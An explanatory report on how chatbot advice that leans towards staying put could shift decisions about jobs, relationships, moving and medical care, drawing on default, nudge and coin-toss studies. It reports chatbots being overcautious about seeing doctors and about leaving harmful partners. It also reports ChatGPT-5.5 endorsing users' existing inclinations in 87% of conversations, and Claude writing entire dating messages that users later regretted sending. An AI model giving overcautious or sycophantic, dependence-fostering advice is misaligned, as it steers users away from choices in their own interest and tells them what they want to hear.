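The experiment could still have missed a modest effect. Maier and colleagues report a Bayes factor of 2.4 for the chatbot against no advice, meaning that the data fit "no difference" only 2.4 times as well as "some difference", which is weak evidence. Based on the published averages and test result, the chatbot's effect on the average donation could plausibly be anything from a fall of about £10 to a rise of about £1. A fall of £3, a tenth of what people gave without advice, would add up to a large sum across millions of donors, but an experiment of this size would usually fail to detect it.

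Donations may have changed so little because ChatGPT-5.5's strong lean towards giving mostly disappeared when it talked to people with views of their own. When the researchers asked it directly how to divide the £97, it gave the full amount to charity all 20 times. In conversation, it suggested giving an average of £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. It also endorsed what the person was inclined to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers.

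Most tests of chatbot advice on moral dilemmas and careers used single questions, which is a reason to be careful with their results. A lean that is clear in one answer may be much weaker after several exchanges with a user who has a preference. It may weaken less when the user has no firm preference.

The set-up had other limits. People in the two advice groups had to state a provisional donation before they talked to an adviser, which may have made them less willing to change it. Only 64% of those who talked to a human adviser believed that the adviser was human, although excluding the doubters did not change the donation results. And a single decision about a possible lottery prize is very different from a decision about a marriage or a job.

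In other settings, advice can change choices that involve money. Maier and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which advice encouraging dishonesty made people more dishonest, whether a person or an AI had written it. That advice pushed everyone the same way, while ChatGPT-5.5 largely went along with each person's preference. A chatbot with a firm lean would be more like the adviser in the earlier experiment, so the donation result doesn't show that such a lean would be harmless.

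### Deference in real conversations

Experiments with a single conversation can't capture people who take their decisions to a chatbot week after week. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for such people in 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. Claude models rated each conversation for several kinds of risk, including "action distortion potential", which arises when a user hands over decisions or actions that depend on personal values.

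Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Moderate cases were more common and were concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with about 5% on health and wellness and less than 1% on software development.

Some users asked Claude what to write to someone they were dating and left almost every decision to it. Claude supplied complete messages, including emojis, and said how many hours to wait before sending them. The users appeared to send these with little or no change and then came back for the next one, sometimes over more than 100 exchanges. Compliance in such cases must be very high, since the users probably wouldn't have written the same words alone. Some later expressed regret and said that the messages had not really been theirs.

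Sharma and colleagues found signs in 0.018% of conversations, or about one in 5,600, that users had acted against their own values. The true figure is probably higher, because someone who regrets a decision months later has little reason to tell the chatbot. User ratings wouldn't reveal the problem either, because people gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for these harms.

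These figures don't measure how many people followed advice. A conversation can score as risky even if the user ignored everything in it, and someone can follow ordinary advice to stay in a job without showing signs of unusual dependence. A lean in advice probably has most of its effect through ordinary conversations like this.

The chat histories that Cheng and colleagues collected give further reason to doubt self-reports. Only 12 of the 52 users correctly named the role they most often gave AI when asking personal questions. They underreported how often they asked it to decide for them and tended to overestimate how often they asked it to help them think. If people misremember what they asked, they may also misremember how much the answer influenced them.

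After seeing an analysis of their own messages, 23 of the 52 said they used AI more than they would like. One said they tended to let it decide when they were stressed or facing a big decision, and went back to working things out themselves once life calmed down. If others do the same, people may defer to AI most on the decisions with the largest consequences. The model's behaviour may also affect how much people defer. In data from a longer study of 1,015 people, Cheng and colleagues found that models biased towards one perspective led users to ask for more judgements and decisions.

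People who ask for a decision may still not obey it. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which people's reactions to a coin flip reflected what they had already wanted. Someone who feels disappointed when a chatbot tells her to stay may have learned that she wants to leave.

### Shifting a choice without recommending anything

A chatbot can influence a decision just by how it describes the options. In *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) had 1,100 people talk to a scripted chatbot that presented one of three decisions adapted from Samuelson and Zeckhauser's 1988 study. In one, people chose between a teaching job at a prestigious east coast college and one at a less prestigious college that offered a better chance of a permanent post.

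When the chatbot described both jobs as new offers, 55% chose College A. When it told people that they already worked there, 70% chose to stay. When it told them that they already worked at College B, 53% chose to move to College A. In a decision about a road safety budget, 51% chose one way of dividing the money when it was the current arrangement, and 14% chose it when the alternative was. The third decision, about investments, showed no significant effect, but its published counts don't match the test result, so either the counts or the result is probably wrong.

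Pilli and Nallur expected the effect to be stronger when people were mentally tired. They put some participants through a taxing conversation first, with sums to work out and details to remember, but this made no significant difference.

The decisions were imaginary, and the participants couldn't question the chatbot. A real employee already knows which job she has, but a chatbot could still emphasise it, for example by calling one option "keeping what you've built" and the other "starting again". The experiment didn't test wording like that, but it does show that people still favour the status quo when the choice comes up in a chat.

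### How defaults work

Defaults are the best-measured way to steer a whole population through inaction. A form might ask people to tick a box if they want to be organ donors, or to tick it if they don't. People have the same options either way, but someone who leaves the box blank becomes a donor only in the second case.

Psychologists have proposed three routes by which this changes what people choose:

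- **Effort.** Leaving the box blank is easier than ticking it, and easier still than filling in a form or finding a notary.
- **Implied endorsement.** People may assume that whoever set the default thinks it is the sensible choice.
- **Reference point.** People may treat the default as something they already have. Giving it up then feels like a loss, and losses tend to weigh more heavily than gains of the same size.

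*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) compared the three routes across 58 sets of results involving 73,675 people. Two trained raters scored how strongly each study's design was likely to activate each route. Defaults had larger effects where the design suggested an endorsement or made the default seem like the status quo, but effort made no detectable difference to the size of the effect.

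Effort may still matter despite that last result, because the studies rarely varied how hard it was to opt out. Governments sometimes do. Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity card, and later required a notarised statement. The raters also judged from descriptions of the studies, and nobody had asked the original participants why they kept the default.

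Defaults and advice can both endorse an option. A default does so implicitly, while a chatbot recommends the option openly and gives reasons. Jachimowicz and colleagues also cite research showing that defaults influence people less when they distrust whoever set them. In the donation experiment, however, donations hardly changed, even though people's high trust in ChatGPT-5.5 might have been expected to increase its influence.

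### A default in a retirement plan

The classic example comes from a large American health care and insurance company. Its employees could save for retirement through a 401(k), a workplace account that takes contributions directly from pay. Until April 1998, they had to sign up. From then on, the company enrolled new employees automatically and put 3% of their pay into a low-risk money market fund. They could opt out or change the contribution rate or the fund at any time.

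*The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2000) compared employees hired in the year after a company began automatically enrolling new staff in its savings plan with those hired in the year before. After 3 to 15 months in the job, 86% of the automatically enrolled group were saving in the plan, compared with 37% of the earlier group. The company had dropped a one-year waiting period at the same time, but a separate comparison suggested that this had little effect.

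The default also reduced differences in participation between employees. In the earlier group, participation ranged from 13% in the lowest-participating pay band to 68% in the highest. Under automatic enrolment, it ranged from 80% to 95%. The default therefore had its largest effect on people who had been least likely to save, many of them young or on low pay.

Automatic enrollment also led some people to save less. Among the automatically enrolled savers, 76% contributed exactly 3%, a rate that only about one in ten savers in the earlier groups had chosen. If the default had affected only those who would not otherwise have joined, about 53% of all the new employees should have been at 3%, but 65% were. Madrian and Shea conclude that the remaining 12% of employees would probably have joined anyway and chosen a different rate, which in most cases would have been higher.

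As a result, the average contribution among savers fell from 7.4% of pay to 4.4%. Participation more than doubled, but multiplying these averages by the participation rates shows that average saving across all employees rose only from about 2.7% of pay to 3.8%. A passage from the published version of the study, quoted in Econlib's *Nudge and Stuck* (2011), reports simulations in which automatic enrolment could lower total saving after only a few years.

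Madrian and Shea attribute the clustering at 3% partly to inertia and partly to employees taking the default as investment advice from the company. The company had set one rate for everyone, and many employees seem to have read it as a judgement about how much they should save. An adviser that leans the same way with everyone would have a similar effect. The default helped people who would otherwise have done nothing, but it probably led some of the more active savers to save less than they would have chosen to.

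### How the effect fades

A default can lose much of its effect over time as people without it make the same choice on their own. At one company described in NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, participation among employees hired before automatic enrolment rose from about 25% in their first month to about 80% by their twentieth. For many of them, automatic enrolment would only have meant joining sooner.

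Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, estimated how much of the effect remains in the long run. They studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both, and compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after each change with 55,937 hired in the year before. For each employee, they calculated the constant contribution rate that would have produced the savings the person kept when they left the firm.

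These policies appeared to raise saving by 2.6% of income when the researchers extrapolated from employees' first year and assumed, as earlier work had suggested, that 85% would accept the yearly increases. Their full estimate was 0.6%, or 77% less. Automatic enrolment alone raised saving by 0.6% of income, the yearly increases added 0.2%, and saving rose by 0.8% at firms that introduced both.

One reason for the difference was that employees without the default raised their contributions faster than those with it. Another was that many employees rejected the yearly increases. Across 21 firms, only 43% of employees accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. Employees also changed jobs often, and many left before they had earned the right to keep all of their employer's contributions. When they left, they withdrew 42% of the money in their accounts.

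Nine firms are a small sample, and other savings schemes have kept more people. In plans run by the investment company Vanguard, about 60% of employees were still accepting the yearly increases after three years. Choi and colleagues note that opt-outs in Britain did not rise significantly when the minimum pension contribution went up in steps from 2% of income to 8%. But opting out also meant giving up a growing employer contribution, so inertia may not have been the only reason workers stayed.

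The same fading could happen with advice. An employee whom a chatbot persuades to wait six months may still leave the following year, so the advice would only have delayed her move. Counting how many people are still in their jobs a month later would therefore overstate the lasting effect. Delay can still harm people if a better job is gone by then, or if they spend the year in a harmful relationship.

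### The average effect and publication bias

Across all 58 sets of results, Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults had an average effect of *d* = 0.68. This measure, Cohen's *d*, expresses the gap between two groups in units of the usual spread among individuals:

*d* = (average with the default − average without it) ÷ standard deviation

In the studies where people chose between two options, making one the default raised its share by 27 percentage points on average. But the results varied widely. Of the 58 effects, 46 were clearly positive, ten were not statistically significant and two were clearly negative. Defaults had larger effects on consumer purchases than on environmental choices, but most of the variation remained unexplained.

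These averages may also be too high. Journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, and a small study can usually reach statistical significance only if its effect looks large. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this bias and found that, if anything, studies with larger effects were missing. They advise caution because one of their tests is unreliable when results vary as much as these do.

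A dispute over nudges in general shows how much correcting for publication bias can matter. Nudges, which include defaults, change how a choice is presented but leave all the options open. In 2022 Mertens and colleagues combined 447 effects and reported an average of *d* = 0.43. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data with a method that averages over several models of how results come to be published. They group defaults under "structure".

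| Type of nudge | Average *d* before correction | After correction | Plausible range after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.00 to 0.14 |
| Information | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.00 |
| Structure | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.00 to 0.43 |
| Assistance | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.00 to 0.07 |

The evidence against an effect was strong for information nudges. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, the data fit "some effect" about as well as "no effect". When Maier, Bartoš and colleagues used only the most precise result from each study, their estimate for structure nudges rose to 0.23. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) recounts that Szászi and colleagues, using a different correction, put the overall average effect at −0.01.

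The blog Data Colada objected that an average over such different interventions means very little. In Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, Maier and his co-authors agreed that the variation is important, and they had already allowed in their original analysis that some nudges might work even if the average one doesn't. The objection is fair, because an average that mixes food labels with automatic pension enrolment is a poor guide to either.

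The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos found that nudges tested by US government teams had much smaller effects than those in academic journals, and they attributed most of the gap to selective publication. After correcting for publication bias, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) found, in the words of their title, *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*.

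This problem affects the retirement evidence less, because that evidence comes from company records covering everyone hired in a given period and the first-year jump in participation is very large. A default can probably move a large share of people when the subject is dull, opting out takes some effort and few of them have a firm view. The typical effect is probably smaller than the 27-point average.

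Time to think may weaken the effect further. *The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) reports four experiments and four pilot studies in which people favored the default more when they decided quickly, and little or not at all when they took longer. The effect may therefore be weaker for someone who writes to a chatbot about leaving her husband, since she has probably been thinking about it for months.

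### Comparing advice with defaults

A default works even on people who never read it, and many of the employees on 3% had probably never looked at their plan. Advice reaches only people who ask for it and then has to persuade them, so the 49-point jump in participation at the American company is a poor guide to how much a chatbot whose advice leans one way could change what people do. The donation experiment, in which a trusted adviser produced no measurable change, may be a better guide for people who already know what they want.

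Advice to do nothing still has some of the advantages of a default. If a chatbot tells an employee to stay in her job, she can follow the advice without doing anything. She already judges the alternatives against that job, and the chatbot's advice adds an endorsement of it. Advice to leave has to overcome both the effort of moving and the feeling of giving something up.

Advice to stay in a job is easier to follow than advice to leave, but that doesn't necessarily mean it has a larger effect. Suppose 100 undecided employees all accept a chatbot's advice. All 100 stay if advised to stay, but only 40 leave if advised to leave, because the other 60 never finish an application. People would appear to follow advice to stay far more often, at 100% against 40%. But switching the advice in either direction changes the outcome for the same 40 people, since the other 60 stay regardless.

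The two kinds of advice differ more in how long their effects last. An employee who stays can still resign next month, just as the savers without automatic enrolment eventually signed up, but one who resigns may not be able to get her job back. Advice to stay may therefore wear off if it is given only once, but a chatbot can repeat it whenever a restless employee consults it.

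## Whether people who stay put would gain from changing

A chatbot that favours the status quo does harm only if the people it holds back would have gained by changing. Many people who are torn over leaving a job or a partner probably would gain, at least over the next six months, but the main evidence is one unusual experiment. When a family moves or a couple separates, the gains and losses can fall on different people. In medicine, whether change helps depends on the condition.

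### The coin-toss experiment

Comparing people who quit with people who stayed can't show whether quitting helped, because the two groups differ in other ways. The quitters may have had better prospects or worse bosses. Levitt (2020), in *Heads or Tails*, avoided this problem by using chance to influence people's choices. In January 2013 he opened a website where anyone struggling with a decision could toss a virtual coin. Visitors picked a question such as "Should I quit my job?" or wrote their own. One side meant making the change within two months, and the other meant keeping things as they were for at least that long. Before the toss, visitors rated their happiness and estimated how likely they were to make the change. About 30% also named a friend or relative whom Levitt could survey.

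The site collected 22,511 usable tosses in about a year, including 2,186 about quitting a job, 1,686 about breaking up and 762 about moving home. Levitt asked people outside the experiment to rate how much each decision mattered. He classed those three decisions and seven others, such as having a child or going back to school, as "important". He surveyed the participants two months and six months after the toss.

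About 56% of people with important decisions did what their coin toss indicated, compared with the 50% expected if the toss had no effect. People who tossed "change" were about 11 percentage points more likely to change than people who tossed "stay". The gap was the same size at both surveys, so for these decisions the toss did more than speed up changes that people would have made a few months later. The toss had no detectable effect on whether people moved house.

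After two months, people who had made an important change because of the coin toss were not clearly happier, but they were more likely to think they had made the right decision. After six months they were happier by an estimated 2.2 points on a ten-point scale, with a plausible range of 0.9 to 3.4. Smaller decisions, such as whether to join a gym or dye one's hair, had no detectable effect on happiness.

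### How the estimate works

Most people would have made the same choice whichever way the coin landed, so the gap in happiness between the two groups was much smaller than 2.2 points. The larger figure is a Wald estimate, a simple form of what economists call instrumental-variable estimation. Levitt's published figures imply the following steps:

1. Chance decided who tossed "change" and who tossed "stay", so the two groups were alike on average beforehand.
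2. Six months later, the "change" group was about 0.24 points happier.
3. The "change" group was also 11.2 percentage points more likely to have made the change.
4. If the toss affected happiness only through the decision, that 11.2% of people must account for the whole gap. Dividing 0.24 by 0.112 gives about 2.2 points each.

As a formula:

effect of changing = (average happiness after "change" − average happiness after "stay") ÷ (share who changed after "change" − share who changed after "stay")

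The two groups have the same number of people who would have quit anyway, and the same number who would never have quit, so both types cancel out when one group is subtracted from the other. The estimate therefore describes only marginal deciders, the roughly one person in nine whose decision the coin settled. As Levitt points out, divorce could be devastating for the average married person and still be right for someone on the edge of leaving.

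Marginal deciders are also the people whom a slight lean in advice is most likely to sway, though the two groups may not match exactly. A chatbot gives reasons and responds to the details of a case, so it may persuade people whom a coin would not. Across all the questions, the coin also influenced people who had thought themselves 20% or 90% likely to change, not only those who had put their chances at 50%.

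If people judged their options correctly, those who were nearly undecided should have done about equally well whether or not they changed. A gain of two points suggests they had been too reluctant to change.

The fourth step is the weakest, because the toss could affect happiness directly. For example, people might feel guilty about ignoring the toss, whether it came up "stay" or "change". Because the calculation divides by such a small number, a direct effect of 0.1 points on one group's average happiness would move the estimate by 0.9 points.

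### How far to trust the result

The participants were mostly young, male and highly educated, and many were fans of Levitt's *Freakonomics* books and podcast. They were also willing to consult a coin toss about decisions as serious as their marriages. Levitt accepts that they were probably readier than most people to follow the coin, but he sees less reason to think that they gained more than others would from changing. He argues that if they were people who put off obviously necessary changes, their happiness should have risen within two months. This argument isn't fully convincing, because someone who has just left a job or a partner may feel worse before feeling better. Still, people who ask a chatbot whether to quit have also sought outside help with a hard decision, so they may resemble the coin-tossers more than the general public does.

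The six-month analysis of important decisions covers 2,874 people from 8,026 coin tosses, partly because many participants dropped out and partly because the experiment ended before some of the second surveys were due. Those who had followed the coin were more likely to reply. Using reports from participants' friends and relatives, Levitt estimated that this difference in response could account for 25% to 30% of the coin's measured influence on important decisions at six months.

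It would be a worse problem if people whose coin came up "change" replied mainly when they were happy and people whose coin came up "stay" replied mainly when they were not. Levitt found no sign of this, but his six-month check covered only 478 people, too few to rule out a moderate difference.

Happiness was also self-reported. Exaggeration is probably not the main explanation for the gap in happiness between people who had changed and people who hadn't, since friends and relatives saw about as large a gap as the participants reported. But that comparison is only a correlation, and too few friends replied for Levitt to repeat the coin-based estimate with their ratings.

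The results for single decisions are very imprecise:

| Decision | Effect of the coin on the share who changed, at six months | Estimated effect of changing on happiness | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All important decisions | 11 points | +2.2 | +0.9 to +3.4 |
| Quit a job | 7 points | +5.2 | +0.7 to +9.7 |
| Break up | 16 points | +2.7 | +0.2 to +5.2 |
| Go back to school | 13 points | 0.0 | −2.5 to +2.5 |
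| Move home | 9 points, not significant | +3.2 | −2.3 to +8.6 |
| Have a child | 19 points | −0.5 | −3.0 to +2.1 |

A gain of 5.2 points from quitting a job is hard to believe, because it would take someone from 4 to about 9 on a ten-point scale. The figure is so large partly because the coin toss led so few people to quit, and the estimate divides the difference in happiness by that small share. At two months the toss had led almost nobody to move home, and the same division gives an impossible gain of 56 points. Quitting and breaking up were the only decisions with a statistically significant gain at six months. Levitt estimated 20 decisions separately, so about one would be expected to reach significance by chance.

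In *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020), a press release about the experiment, Levitt recommends choosing change whenever you can't decide. The pooled result gives that rule some support, but the results for having a child and going back to school do not. A chatbot that applied the rule to everyone would itself lean towards leaving, and would reach many people who are much less torn than the coin-tossers were.

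### Jobs

People may stay too long in a job partly because they misjudge what they could earn elsewhere. In *Worker Beliefs About Outside Options* (2024), Jäger, Roth and colleagues asked German employees how their pay would change if they had to leave their job and find another in the same occupation within three months. They compared the answers with payroll records for former co-workers who had left and been unemployed at least briefly. The typical employee expected no change in pay. Where moving would have changed a worker's pay by 10%, workers expected a change of only about 1%.

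This mistake makes workers at low-paying firms too pessimistic about their pay elsewhere. Those at a firm about a quarter of the way up the pay ranking underestimated it by about ten percentage points. Workers at high-paying firms may be too optimistic, although only one of the study's two ways of estimating outside pay showed this. Advice to stay would therefore do the most harm at low-paying firms, while some people at high-paying firms might be right to take it.

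The same mistake could help explain the coin-toss result. People who underestimate their pay elsewhere will feel torn about moves that would clearly benefit them, so a push towards leaving would, on average, help them.

Jäger and colleagues tested whether better information changes people's plans in a 2022 experiment with 2,468 employees. About half saw the average pay of people of the same age, sex, education, occupation and region. Those who had underestimated it became more hopeful about their prospects. For every ten-point rise in what people thought they could earn elsewhere, the probability they gave of quitting rose by 2.6 points (the average was 23% among those who saw no pay figures). They also became more likely to say they would look for another job or ask for a raise.

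People stated these intentions at the end of an online survey, and the researchers didn't check who later quit. Higher pay may also come with longer hours or a worse commute. Even so, the experiment suggests that a chatbot could help people without pushing them all in one direction, by telling them what similar workers earn. Its figures might be slightly off, but the average error that Trabelsi and colleagues found for ordinary US jobs is smaller than the error many workers at low-paying firms make about themselves.

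### Moving home

Levitt's coin toss provides no useful evidence on moving, but a 1973 volcanic eruption in Iceland's Westman Islands does. Lava covered about a third of the houses in a town, and families who lost their homes were much more likely to leave for good. *The Gift of Moving* (Nakamura, Sigurdsson and Steinsson, 2022) therefore uses the lava as Levitt used his coin.

Moving because of the lava greatly increased education and lifetime earnings for people who were children at the time, although the estimates have wide margins of error. Their parents ended up slightly worse off. Nakamura and colleagues think the children gained by finding work that suited them better. A child who was good at fishing might have done well to stay, while one with a talent for law had little use for it in the town. The town had relatively high incomes, so the children did not gain simply by going somewhere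 richer.

Advice that was right for parents deciding whether to move could therefore have been wrong for their children. A chatbot that considers only the person asking may advise families to stay even when they would gain a great deal overall by moving.

The eruption differs from ordinary advice in two ways. It uprooted people who had no thought of leaving as well as those who were undecided. Losing a house can also affect a family in ways unrelated to moving, such as through lost savings or the shock of the disaster. The children's gains may therefore be a poor guide to what a family considering a move should expect.

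### Relationships

Levitt's coin toss is again the closest thing to a randomised trial of leaving a partner. He estimated that breaking up raised happiness by 2.7 points. The participants were mostly young, so probably few were ending long marriages with children. Levitt also measured the happiness of only one member of each couple.

Evidence on marriage comes from American states, which made divorce easier over several decades. Many introduced unilateral divorce, which lets one spouse end a marriage without the other's consent, and they did so at different times. *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law*, by Stevenson and Wolfers, uses these differences in timing to compare states before and after the change. Suicides fell substantially among women after the change but did not change significantly among men. Domestic violence fell sharply for both sexes, and there were signs that fewer women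 were killed by their partners.

Some of these gains may have gone to people who never divorced. A violent husband has more to lose when his wife can leave without his agreement, so having that option may protect her even if she stays. The results therefore show the value of being able to leave, which is not quite the same as the value of leaving. They still matter for advice, because someone who comes to believe they can't leave may lose part of that protection.

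Divorce often does some harm to the couple's children. *Divorce, Family Arrangements, and Children's Adult Outcomes* (Johnston, Jones and Pope, 2025) compares siblings whose parents divorced. A child who was five at the time spent about ten more years of childhood in a divided family than a sibling who was fifteen. Children who spent longer in a divided family earned less as adults and were less likely to live at college. They were also more likely to have a baby in their teens, go to prison or die young. A chart in NBER's *Parental Divorce and Children's Long-Term Outcomes* shows the largest effect, about six percentiles, for children who were one year old at the divorce, with the effect shrinking towards zero for those who were nearly 25.

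Between 25% and 60% of these effects came from changes in household income, neighbourhood and distance from a parent. Parents who can stay near each other and avoid a large fall in income might therefore spare their children some of the harm. Children who grew up under laws that allowed unilateral divorce also had poorer outcomes as young adults, according to a 2004 study by Gruber cited in *The Long-Term Effects of the Divorce Revolution*.

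This evidence doesn't show that an undecided couple should stay together for the children. Johnston and colleagues studied divorces in general, while advice mostly sways couples who could go either way. Comparing siblings also can't show how the marriage would have gone if it had continued. *How Does Parental Divorce Affect Children's Long-Term Outcomes* (Frimmel, Halla and Winter-Ebmer, 2024) argues that the realistic alternative to divorce is often a home full of conflict, and that some children may be better off after a divorce.

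The case for caution about leaving is therefore strongest for couples who have young children and are unhappy but not in serious conflict, and weakest where a partner is violent or controlling. In van Nuenen's test, models' advice moved only slightly towards leaving when they detected harm, so the people it discouraged from leaving probably included some with the most to gain from doing so.

### When waiting is worth it

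Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open, as an employee does by staying for now, its option value. Suppose a woman with a secure job has an offer from a start-up that has a 60% chance of securing more funding and will find out in six months. If it gets the funding, moving will leave her £30,000 better off over the next few years, and if it doesn't, £20,000 worse off. The start-up will hold the job for her, but waiting will cost her £3,000 in lost pay. Her current employer won't take her back once she has left.

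| What she does | Calculation | Average gain compared with never moving |
|---|---|---|
| Moves now | 0.6 × £30,000 − 0.4 × £20,000 | £10,000 |
| Waits, then moves only if the funding arrives | 0.6 × £30,000 − £3,000 | £15,000 |
| Waits, learns nothing and then moves | £10,000 − £3,000 | £7,000 |

Moving now is better than never moving, but waiting for the news is better still. Waiting costs her £3,000 but spares her a 40% chance of losing £20,000, which is an average loss of £8,000. If she would learn nothing in the meantime, waiting would waste the £3,000. The case for waiting also depends on how hard the move is to undo. If her employer would take her back and a failed move cost her only £4,000 in total, moving now would be worth £16,400 on average, slightly more than waiting.

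"Give it another six months" is therefore good advice when she will learn something useful, can't easily reverse the move and loses little by waiting. A chatbot could ask about all three before recommending a delay. People can often get the information without waiting or committing, for example by applying for other jobs while keeping their own or renting in a new city before selling a house.

Waiting can also close off choices, so staying put has option value only if the alternative will still be available later. Job offers expire, and a couple who put off deciding whether to have a child may find that they can no longer have one.

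If option value had given the people who were torn in the coin-toss experiment good reason to wait, pushing them to change should have made them worse off on average. They seem to have gained instead, so they were probably waiting too long. But six months is too short to reveal every harm from an irreversible step, such as a smaller pension or regret that comes years later.

### Medical care

Medicine has better evidence than the other domains because doctors can randomly assign patients to treatment or to waiting. People who join such trials have agreed to accept either, so they are somewhat like people whose decision could go either way. The trials' results differ on whether treatment is better than waiting.

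Early treatment for HIV was clearly better than waiting. In the START trial, published in 2015, 4,685 people with HIV whose immune systems were still fairly strong either began treatment at once or waited until their immune cell counts fell. Over about three years, 4.1% of those who waited died or became seriously ill, compared with 1.8% of those who started immediately.

Some heart patients would have made the right choice by refusing drugs out of omission bias. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested drugs that stopped irregular heartbeats in people who had survived a heart attack. Doctors had expected the drugs to save lives. In results from 1991, 63 of the 755 patients taking one of two of these drugs died within about ten months, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo.

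Early prostate cancer falls in between. Hamdy and colleagues (2023) followed 1,643 British men who had surgery, radiotherapy or regular monitoring. After about 15 years, roughly 3% of the monitored men had died of the cancer, similar to the share in the other two groups. The cancer had spread in 9.4% of the monitored men, compared with about 5% of the others. But many of the monitored men had avoided or postponed the incontinence and sexual problems that treatment can cause. About 60% eventually had surgery or radiotherapy, so for most of them monitoring kept that option open.

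These trials compare treatments after a diagnosis, but people more often ask chatbots whether to see a doctor at all. There is less evidence on that decision. A 2019 Cochrane review of trials with more than 250,000 people found that general health checks had little or no effect on deaths. But most of those people had no particular complaint, so the review doesn't show whether someone with a new pain should book an appointment.

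Chatbots' tendency to err towards more care for ordinary symptoms can be reasonable if missing a serious illness is much worse than making an unnecessary appointment. If it is 1,000 times as bad, for example, seeing a doctor is the better choice whenever the chance of serious illness is above about one in 1,000, even if almost all the appointments turn out to be unnecessary. Some of the answers that Kopka and colleagues counted as overcautious may have been sensible by that standard. The same reasoning doesn't justify sending people with obvious colds to an emergency department, where an unnecessary visit is worse than an unnecessary appointment and the chance of finding anything serious is very small.

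## How small shifts add up across a population

A chatbot that slightly lowers each person's chance of making a change can prevent tens of thousands of changes if enough people consult it. The number depends on three quantities:

change in decisions = people deciding × share who ask the chatbot × change in each asker's chance of acting

Suppose that 10 million people are deciding this year whether to leave a job. If 30% of them ask a chatbot, and its advice lowers each asker's chance of leaving by 2 percentage points, 60,000 fewer people leave:

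10,000,000 × 0.30 × 0.02 = 60,000

The 2-point shift depends on both how far the advice leans and how often people follow it. For example, 8% of askers might hear "stay" from the chatbot when they would otherwise have heard "leave", and a quarter of that 8% might stay as a result.

A second multiplication gives the effect on welfare:

total welfare effect = change in decisions × average gain or loss per changed decision

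If each of the 60,000 would have been £2,000 better off leaving, the total loss is £120 million, or £40 for each person who asked. The average gain or loss is usually the hardest number to estimate, as the coin-toss results showed.

Surveys give a rough idea of how many people ask AI for advice. The health research organisation KFF (2026) found that 16% of US adults had used it to help decide whether to see a doctor or seek care, which is close to Pew's figure. Many adults had no such decision to make, so the share among those who did is probably higher. According to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’*, 27% of American adult internet users use AI for personal or social purposes. Of these, 39% (about one in ten of all adult internet users) had asked it about their career or education, and 31% (about one in twelve) had asked about major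 family matters such as whether to have children or where to live.

### Measured values from a hospital

*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment at a public hospital in China that provides real numbers for the formula. The researchers offered a health chatbot to a random half of the patients who booked online with certain doctors. Their main analysis covers 11,666 visits. Only 17.1% of the patients offered the chatbot used it, but across everyone offered it, the share of visits ending in a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points, from about 87%. The share that included a diagnostic test rose by 2.7 points, from about 23%.

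Among patients who used it, the chatbot reduced prescriptions by an estimated 27 percentage points and increased tests by 16. Multiplying 27 by 17.1%, the share who used the chatbot, gives 4.6. This is consistent with the formula but doesn't independently check it, because the researchers got the 27 by dividing 4.6 by that share, much as Levitt did with his coin. At the same rate of use, offering the chatbot before a million similar visits would mean about 46,000 fewer visits with a prescription and 27,000 more with a test.

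Both changes match the direction of the advice. The chatbot attached a warning to 91% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine and 88% of its mentions of antibiotics, but recommended tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. It also usually raised these subjects itself. Patients brought up ordinary medication in 11% of exchanges, while the chatbot brought it up in 59% of its replies.

This advice leans against drugs and towards tests, rather than towards the status quo. When the researchers sent the patients' opening messages to six widely used models, all six recommended tests far more readily than drugs, although some were much more cautious about drugs than others.

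Chinese hospitals have a history of overprescribing, so some of these changes were probably improvements. Chen, Li and colleagues don't estimate whether patients were better off overall.

### Why independent errors cancel and shared ones don't

People misjudge big decisions without any help from a chatbot, and some of these errors cancel out across a population. How much they cancel depends on whether people make the same mistakes. Suppose that each of *n* people makes an error with variance *s*² (the average squared distance from the mean), and that *r* is the correlation between any two people's errors. Then:

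variance of the total = *ns*²(1 − *r*) + *n*²*rs*²

The *n* individual variances add up to *ns*². Each person's error is also correlated with everyone else's, which adds *n*(*n* − 1) terms of *rs*² each. Regrouping these terms gives the formula.

The first term, *ns*²(1 − *r*), is the variance from the part of each error that is particular to one person. It grows in proportion to *n*, so its square root, the standard deviation, grows with the square root of *n*. With 100 times as many people, this part of the typical error in the total is ten times as large, but divided by the population it is a tenth as large.

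The second term, *n*²*rs*², covers what people have in common. Its standard deviation grows in proportion to the population, so adding people doesn't make it smaller relative to the population's size.

For a yes-or-no decision, the variance is at most 0.25, which occurs when each answer is equally likely. If the 3 million askers in the example decide independently, the standard deviation of the number who leave is therefore at most √(3,000,000 × 0.25), or about 870. Even a tiny correlation makes it much larger:

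| Correlation between askers | Standard deviation of the number who leave |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 870 |
| 0.0001 | about 15,000 |
| 0.01 | about 150,000 |

A new version of a chatbot could create such a correlation. If one release happens to be more cautious than the last, all its users get more cautious advice at the same time. The next release may be bolder, so these shared errors can cancel out over the years even though they don't cancel out across people.

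A constant lean works differently because it moves the average itself. Each person's error can have three parts:

error = *b* + *C* + *e*

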